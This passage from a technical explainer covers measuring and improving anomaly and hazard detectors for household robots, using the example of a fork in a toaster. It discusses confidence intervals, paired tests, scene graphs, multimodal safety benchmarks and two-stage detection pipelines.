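Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of images and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the detector flagged 12 of 100 images, the centre of the interval would be 13.4% and the half-width 6.4 percentage points, so it would run from 7.0% to 19.8%. The formula also works for very low counts. If the detector flagged none of 100 images, the interval would run from 0% to 3.7%.

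The pooled rate of 46% doesn't show that the detector catches most unseen objects but misses 88% of the odd rearrangements. The pooled rate also depends on the mix of pictures. The same detector would catch 63% of a set with 50 odd rearrangements and 150 unseen objects, but 29% of a set with 150 odd rearrangements and 50 unseen objects. *Hypergraph Normal World Models for Logical Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing logical and structural anomalies separately, each against the same normal images.

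Even at 20%, the top of the interval for odd rearrangements, the detector would miss four out of five. It should not be the only safeguard against a fork in the toaster, whether or not the difference between 12% and 5% is real.

The raw scores can show whether a better threshold or scoring method might help. If the odd picture scores higher than its ordinary partner in 90 of 100 pairs, the embedding contains a usable signal that the current threshold mostly misses. If it scores higher in only 52, changing the threshold won't help, but another scoring method or encoder might.

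### How many scenes are enough

*RoboLab* (2026) reports that with ten trials and a rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task, which reduces the margin to about ten points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, also recommends 100 trials for robot tests and notes that some large benchmarks publish no intervals.

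These calculations assume independent trials. Suppose the tester stages 20 odd scenes and takes five nearly identical frames of each. If the detector flags every frame from two scenes, counting frames gives 10 of 100 and an interval of 6% to 17%. But the independent trials are the scenes, so the correct count is 2 of 20, and the interval is 3% to 30%.

Researchers who test language models have the same problem with related questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports standard errors more than three times as large when the calculation accounts for groups of related questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library, resamples whole groups instead of single observations. But *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, warns that such adjustments can be unreliable when there are few groups.

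The best solution is to stage more scenes with more objects. A tester can learn little about how the detector would respond to a knife in a socket from a hundred pictures of one fork in one toaster, even if they set up the scene afresh each time. Staging 100 ordinary and 100 odd rearrangements would take just under seven hours at two minutes each.

### When to use a paired test

A paired test is appropriate when each odd picture has an ordinary partner taken with the same objects, camera position and light. McNemar's test, which Liu, Sun and colleagues use for paired changes in success, counts only the pairs in which the detector flagged one picture but not the other. If the detector is equally likely to flag either version, it should flag the odd picture in about half of those pairs.

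The totals of 12 and 5 are not enough for this test, because the same totals can come from different pairs:

| Both flagged | Only the odd picture flagged | Only the ordinary picture flagged | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pairs | 12 pairs | 5 pairs | 0.14 |
| 3 pairs | 9 pairs | 2 pairs | 0.07 |
| 5 pairs | 7 pairs | 0 pairs | 0.016 |

The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the detector were equally likely to respond to either version. In the last row, it is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 0.016. The tester therefore has to record the result for each pair. McNemar's test can also compare two detectors on the same pictures.

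If the ordinary and odd pictures aren't paired, Fisher's exact test is appropriate. For 12 of 100 against 5 of 100, it gives a p-value of about 0.13. Both tests treat their pairs or pictures as independent, so repeated frames of one scene should still count only once.

The tester should name the comparison between odd and ordinary rearrangements as the main one before running the detector. With six comparisons and no main one, a difference may look convincing by chance. *evalci* offers Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of six p-values to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.008. The 0.016 in the last row would not meet that threshold if it were the smallest of the six.

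## Methods that represent relations between objects

If a detector in a household test flags the waffle iron but misses the fork in the toaster at every threshold, the builder needs a method that directly represents the relation between the fork and the toaster.

| Method | What it needs | How it could miss the fork |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads a description of the scene | A description that states the relation | The description lists "fork" and "toaster" but leaves out "in" |
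| A multimodal model looks at the image | General knowledge of household dangers, and a clear view | The model overlooks the fork among other objects |
| A program counts relations between objects | Many images of this home, with correctly named relations | The program records "near" instead of "in" |
| A detector learns from misplaced objects | Thousands of labelled examples | The examples include nothing similar |
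| An encoder learns to separate relations | Captions or images that differ only in a relation | The text embeddings improve but the image embeddings don't |

The first two methods use general knowledge to assess a scene, so they can detect a danger without any record of the home. For the same reason, they may fail to flag an arrangement that is new to this home but common elsewhere.

### Describing the scene in words

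Elhafsi and colleagues built their driving monitor around a written description:

1. The object detector OWL-ViT lists the objects in the camera image and where they are.
2. A program inserts the list into a prompt with worked examples. In one, a pedestrian's bright green balloon counts as an anomaly because the car might take it for a green light.
3. For each object, a language model answers whether it is common, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it can cause an unsafe manoeuvre.
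4. The model labels each object as normal or anomalous, then does the same for the whole scene.

A kitchen version would use the model to check whether an object makes the next action unsafe. The model could flag pressing the lever as unsafe from the description "fork in the toaster", but not from the list "fork, toaster", which names two ordinary kitchen objects without saying how they are related. Elhafsi and colleagues make the same point by comparing "truck carrying a traffic light" with "traffic light".

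With OWL-ViT's descriptions, the monitor caught 92% of the anomalies and flagged 12% of the anomaly-free frames in the same episodes. A single alarm counted as catching an anomaly, so random alarms at that rate would have caught 72% of anomalies that stayed in view for ten frames. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions instead, the monitor caught every anomaly and flagged 5% of the anomaly-free frames. On ordinary drives past traffic lights, correct descriptions reduced false alarms from 46% of frames to 15%.

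Some errors remained even when the description was accurate. The language model took "a house on the sidewalk" to mean that a house was blocking the way. In two other cases, listing the same objects in a different order reversed the model's answer. The researchers used text-davinci-003, a model from 2022, and newer models may reason better.

### Asking a multimodal model about the image

A multimodal model accepts images as well as text, so it doesn't need a separate description. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested such models in a simulated home, and a later revision includes models from 2026. Each hazard is an object in a dangerous place, such as paper beside a lit stove, an appliance in a sink or a knife within a child's reach. The model moves around for up to 20 steps and reports the hazards it finds. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks and 3,000 hazards.

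| Inspector | Hazards found | Reports that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, on a sample of 50 tasks | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 29.9% | 41.4% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.2% | 30.4% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 11.6% | 47.2% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after training | 37.1% | 58.3% | 45.3% |

F1 combines the two percentages before it and is high only if both are high. For electric-shock hazards, the category closest to a fork in a toaster, GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 27.6%. This was partly because it explored poorly: 58% of its actions were turns, and it walked very little. A robot already standing at the toaster has an easier task because it doesn't need to explore first.

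GPT-5.5 did better when it was told what to look for. Yao and colleagues had used it to filter candidate hazards, giving it ten views of each and naming the intended danger. It accepted 580 of 3,042 candidates, and a person who checked 116 of the 580 found no mistakes. The extra views may explain much of the difference, but a builder should still compare a general question, such as "Is anything unsafe here?", with a specific one, such as "Is there anything other than bread in the toaster?"

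Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HomeGuard*, tested single images together with an instruction. "Heat food in the microwave" is dangerous if the food is in a metal bowl but not if the bowl is ceramic. The researchers edited real photographs to make both unsafe and safe versions, then tested models on 512 unsafe and 272 safe images:

| Model | Unsafe images flagged | Unsafe images with the right danger named | Safe images flagged |
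|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.6% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| Gemini-3-pro | 87.5% | 61.0% | 25.2% |
| HomeGuard-8B | 91.0% | 74.9% | 13.1% |

The team trained its own model, HomeGuard-8B, to mark the objects involved before judging the danger. Gemini-3-pro flagged many unsafe images without naming the actual danger, so some of its correct flags may have been lucky guesses. The metal and ceramic bowls differ in material, not position, so recognizing metal in a microwave would be enough to tell them apart. Telling a fork in a toaster from a fork beside it could be harder, because only the position differs.

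*SafeRelBench* (2026) compares household tasks whose safety depends on a spatial relation with similar tasks where it doesn't. Across 507 samples and seven robot-control systems based on multimodal models, failures to act safely were closely tied to the spatial relations, not just to the general difficulty of the tasks. The systems often identified a plausible next action but did not recognize whether it was too early to take it.

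Helping a model find the relevant objects can improve its judgement. When Lu and colleagues gave the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B the correct boxes around those objects, it flagged 84.7% of the unsafe images instead of 66.7%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 29.3% to 22.8%. A kitchen robot that is about to use the toaster can send the model a close-up of it.

*SafetyALFRED* (2026), a benchmark that adds hazards to simulated kitchen tasks, also suggests that perception is a bottleneck. From images alone, the best openly available model recognized 39.5% of the hazards on average, and the best closed model recognized 52.5%. Adding a text description of the scene helped with most kinds of hazard.

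These checks are slow. Lu and colleagues report a rate of 0.102 per second for HomeGuard-8B and 0.034 for the model it is based on. If the unit is checks per second, one check takes about 10 seconds with HomeGuard-8B and 29 seconds with the base model. That is acceptable before pressing a lever but far too slow for checking every camera image.

### Giving a language model a scene graph

A scene graph stores each object as a node and each relation as a labelled edge between two nodes. For the toaster scene, one edge would run from "fork" to "toaster" with the label "in". Moving the fork to the counter changes that label, even if the picture changes very little.

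Mullen, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Don't forget to put the milk back!*, used scene graphs to find household dangers. Their dataset, SafetyDetect, has 1,000 scenes from the VirtualHome simulator, each with up to five hazards. Their method turns each graph into short texts such as "medication INSIDE livingroom ON floor". A language model then classifies each text as normal, unsafe, unsanitary or unsafe for children.

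| What the language model received | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| List of objects, with examples and categories | 12.4% |
| Description of the scene, with examples and categories | 21.5% |
| Relations from the graph, with examples but no categories | 38.8% |
| Relations from the graph, with examples and categories | 94.0% |
| The same, with reasoning in the examples | 96.0% |

Replacing the description with relations from the graph, while keeping the same examples and categories, raised the detection rate from 21.5% to 94.0%. But even with the relations, the model missed most of the anomalies when the researchers asked it to pick them out instead of classifying every relation.

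The 96.0% figure does not measure false alarms. Mullen and colleagues report seeing few, but they could not measure a rate because the simulator's own graph contained odd relations. Its designers had built some objects by stacking others, and the language model flagged those stacks too.

Many of the hazards also don't test arrangement. Six of the 13 types, covering 1,204 of the 2,574 hazards, depend on where an object is, such as medicine on the floor or milk left out of the fridge. The others mostly involve spills or an object's condition, such as a broken glass.

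Anyone who reuses the method should check which relations reach the language model. The program kept only the room and the surface under each object, so it could reduce a fork in a toaster to a fork in the kitchen, even if the graph recorded that the fork was in the toaster. Mullen and colleagues describe a similar problem with "box INSIDE livingroom ON floor", which sounds harmless but may describe a box blocking a doorway.

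They also tried the method on a real robot, in 20 experiments in one room with a few objects. It found 82.7% of the hazards. The program that built the graph from camera images could not distinguish fresh produce from rotten and often missed spills.

### Counting relations in one home

A scene graph can also support a novelty detector that uses no information about danger. The detector counts how often each relation occurs in the nominal set and flags relations that are rare or absent in that set.

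Suppose 200 images in the nominal set show both the fork and the toaster, and the program can choose among five relations: beside, behind, in front of, on and in. Each image has exactly one of them. The anomaly score of a relation can then be:

score = −ln[(images with this relation + 1) ÷ (images with both objects + 5)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Adding 1 to each count, which adds 5 to the total, keeps the score of an unseen relation finite.

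| Relation between fork and toaster | Images in the nominal set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Beside | 180 | 0.12 |
| Behind | 20 | 2.28 |
| In | 0 | 5.32 |

With a threshold of 4, the detector flags a fork in the toaster but accepts a fork in the less common position behind it. A yellow lamp doesn't affect the result unless it causes the program to interpret the scene incorrectly.

The score doesn't detect new pairs. If a toothbrush and a breadboard have never appeared together, every relation between them scores −ln(1/5), or 1.61, which is below the threshold in this example. The builder therefore needs a separate count of pairs to catch them. An unseen relation exceeds the threshold only after at least 50 images of the pair.

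Frames from one session are nearly identical, so each relation should count only once per session. The robot would then need about 50 sessions with both objects in view.

Researchers have tested the idea on photographs of dining rooms and offices. Schween, Kruse and Rosenhahn (2026) compare their method, BUSSARD, with an earlier one by Lai and colleagues. The earlier method counts object-relation-object triplets such as "plate on chair" and treats the rarest as anomalies, so it can flag relations that are rare but normal. It also treats "person" and "human" as unrelated. BUSSARD instead turns each word of a triplet into an embedding, compresses the three embeddings together and estimates how likely the result is among normal triplets.

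This raised the AUROC from 90.5% to 97.9% in dining rooms and from 82.5% to 95.3% in offices. But the relations themselves contributed little. In dining rooms, a version that used only the two objects still reached 95.2%. An unusual pair of linked objects, such as a plate and a chair, was often enough without the relation. Accuracy may therefore be lower for objects that often appear together, such as a fork and a toaster.

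The scores also depend on the scene graph containing the anomaly. The program that builds the graph keeps the 30 relations with the highest confidence in each image, and it tends to assign lower confidence to unusual ones. Schween and colleagues found some of the anomalies missing from those 30 and added them by hand. A detector in a home would not have this correction, so it could miss a relation such as "fork in toaster".

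*A Differentiable 3D Scene Graph Metric via Contextual Hellinger Triplet Geometry* (2026) describes a related failure in a method for training scene-graph programs. When a relation is rare or ambiguous, the program may replace it with a more common one that suits the scene. In cluttered rooms, "front" or "right" can become "close by". If "in" became "close by" in the same way, a fork in a toaster would be recorded as a fork near a toaster, which is an ordinary arrangement.

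Misread relations can cause false alarms. If each of 30 relations in an image has an independent 1% chance of being misread as one the household has never had, 26% of ordinary images would contain at least one false anomaly. The builder could reduce this by counting only relations that involve a few dangerous appliances.

Measuring depth may make the relations more reliable. *LLM-enhanced Scene Graph Learning for Household Rearrangement* (2024) combines images from a depth camera into a 3D model of the home. A program outlines the objects in each image, computes a CLIP embedding for each and projects the outlines into the model. It merges outlines that overlap and have similar embeddings, and each merged object becomes a node. A novelty detector could then use the positions of the fork and toaster to tell "in" from "in front of", which can look the same in a flat image. This would work only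 if the fork's thin handle showed up clearly in the depth data.

### Learning from misplaced objects

A detector can learn from examples of objects in the wrong place instead of counting relations. In *TIDEE*, Sarch, Fang and colleagues (2022) trained such a detector for a simulated robot that tidies rooms. They created 8,000 messy training scenes by dropping objects in random places or pushing them in random directions. The simulator labeled objects in their original positions as in place and moved objects as out of place.

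The team compared a detector that uses visual features with one that reads sentences about relations, such as "The alarm clock is on the sofa." A third combined both. The table gives their average precision for finding out-of-place objects:

| Detector | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Sentences about relations | 16.7% |
| Visual features | 37.2% |
| Both | 38.9% |
| Sentences based on perfect object positions and names | 85.2% |

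The last row shows that simple relations are informative when the robot perceives the scene perfectly. With real perception, they added little to the visual features.

Sarch and colleagues acknowledge that random pushes may not produce the mistakes that people make. Random pushes are also unlikely to leave a fork upright in a toaster. The sentences used only "supported by", "next to" and "closest to", with no separate term for "inside", and the detector ignored whether objects were open or closed. A builder would have to add the missing relations and examples of them.

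Sarch and colleagues could also correct the detector with a sentence. It initially gave alarm clocks on desks about a 10% probability of being out of place. After they briefly trained it further with the sentence "alarm clock is supported by desk" labeled as out of place, the probability rose to between 62% and 76% in three test scenes. A household could add its own rules the same way, but someone would have to think of each rule first.

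For a different task, the robot saw a tidy room and later had to find what had moved. It listed each object's relations on both visits and treated the object as moved if the ratio of unchanged to changed relations fell below 0.35. An object with three relations would count as moved only if all three changed, because one unchanged and two changed gives a ratio of 0.5. A fork that moves from beside the toaster into it might still be "next to" the toaster and the breadbox, in which case the rule would miss it. For dangerous appliances, a single changed relation should be enough to raise an alarm.

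Newer training methods need more detailed supervision. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 3,158 recorded inspections with written reasoning for each step, and this training produced the improvement shown in the earlier table. Lu and colleagues trained a model on 10,257 unsafe and 5,710 safe scenes, with boxes around the relevant objects and explanations of the danger. Both models learn which arrangements are dangerous in general, but not which are new to a particular home.

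### Training an encoder to separate relations

A builder who wants to keep comparing embeddings could look for an encoder whose training emphasizes relations. One approach adds hard-negative captions, which use nearly the same words as the true caption but describe the wrong scene. For a picture of a fork in a toaster, the false caption might be "a toaster in a fork" or "a fork beside a toaster". Since the true and false captions both contain "fork" and "toaster", those words can't identify the right one, so training favors learning the relation.

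But the model can improve at this task by changing only its text embeddings, as Koishigarina and colleagues did with their matrix. That would not change the scores of a memory-based detector, because it uses only image embeddings. A better result on a caption test is therefore not evidence of better novelty detection.

The image encoder would have to change instead. In the five-vector model of a kitchen image, a shadow on the counter can lower the similarity as much as moving the fork into the toaster does. If training doubled the relation vector's length to 0.4 and changed nothing else, the similarity for the moved fork would fall from 0.958 to 0.923. The similarity for the shadowed frame would stay at about 0.96, so a threshold could separate the two.

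The longer vector would also make harmless moves stand out more, such as moving a fork from one side of the toaster to the other. The builder therefore has to compare the old and new encoders on both odd and ordinary rearrangements, setting a new threshold for each encoder.

### Combining a fast score with a slower check

Sinha and colleagues' two-stage design could use an embedding score as the fast detector and a multimodal model as the slower second stage. The multimodal model can then remove false alarms, but it can't catch novel scenes that the detector misses, because it receives only the scenes that the detector flags.

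Suppose the embedding detector flags 12% of odd rearrangements, as in the invented household test, and passes them to the slower model, which correctly recognizes 90% of them. Together they catch 0.12 × 0.90, or 10.8%, of odd rearrangements. Even if the slower model made no mistakes, they would catch only 12%.

Lowering the first stage's threshold sends more scenes to the slower second-stage model, which soon runs out of time to check them. If each check takes ten seconds, 360 false alarms an hour would keep that model fully occupied. Grouping neighbouring images would reduce the load.

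The two methods can also run side by side, so that the robot stops if either one raises an alarm. Elhafsi and colleagues recommend studying how to combine them because they have different weaknesses. In their driving tests, the language model detected 9% of the object detector's mistakes, while SCOD, which measures the object detector's uncertainty, detected 80%. Both had false positive rates above 40%, so neither would have been usable alone at those settings.

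For the toaster, the robot could run the slower check every time it is about to press the lever, even if the embedding score is normal. It would take a close-up and query the multimodal model. At ten presses a day, the checks would take less than two minutes in total. If the model wrongly flagged 13% of safe scenes, as HomeGuard-8B did, someone in the household would have to look into the toaster about once a day.
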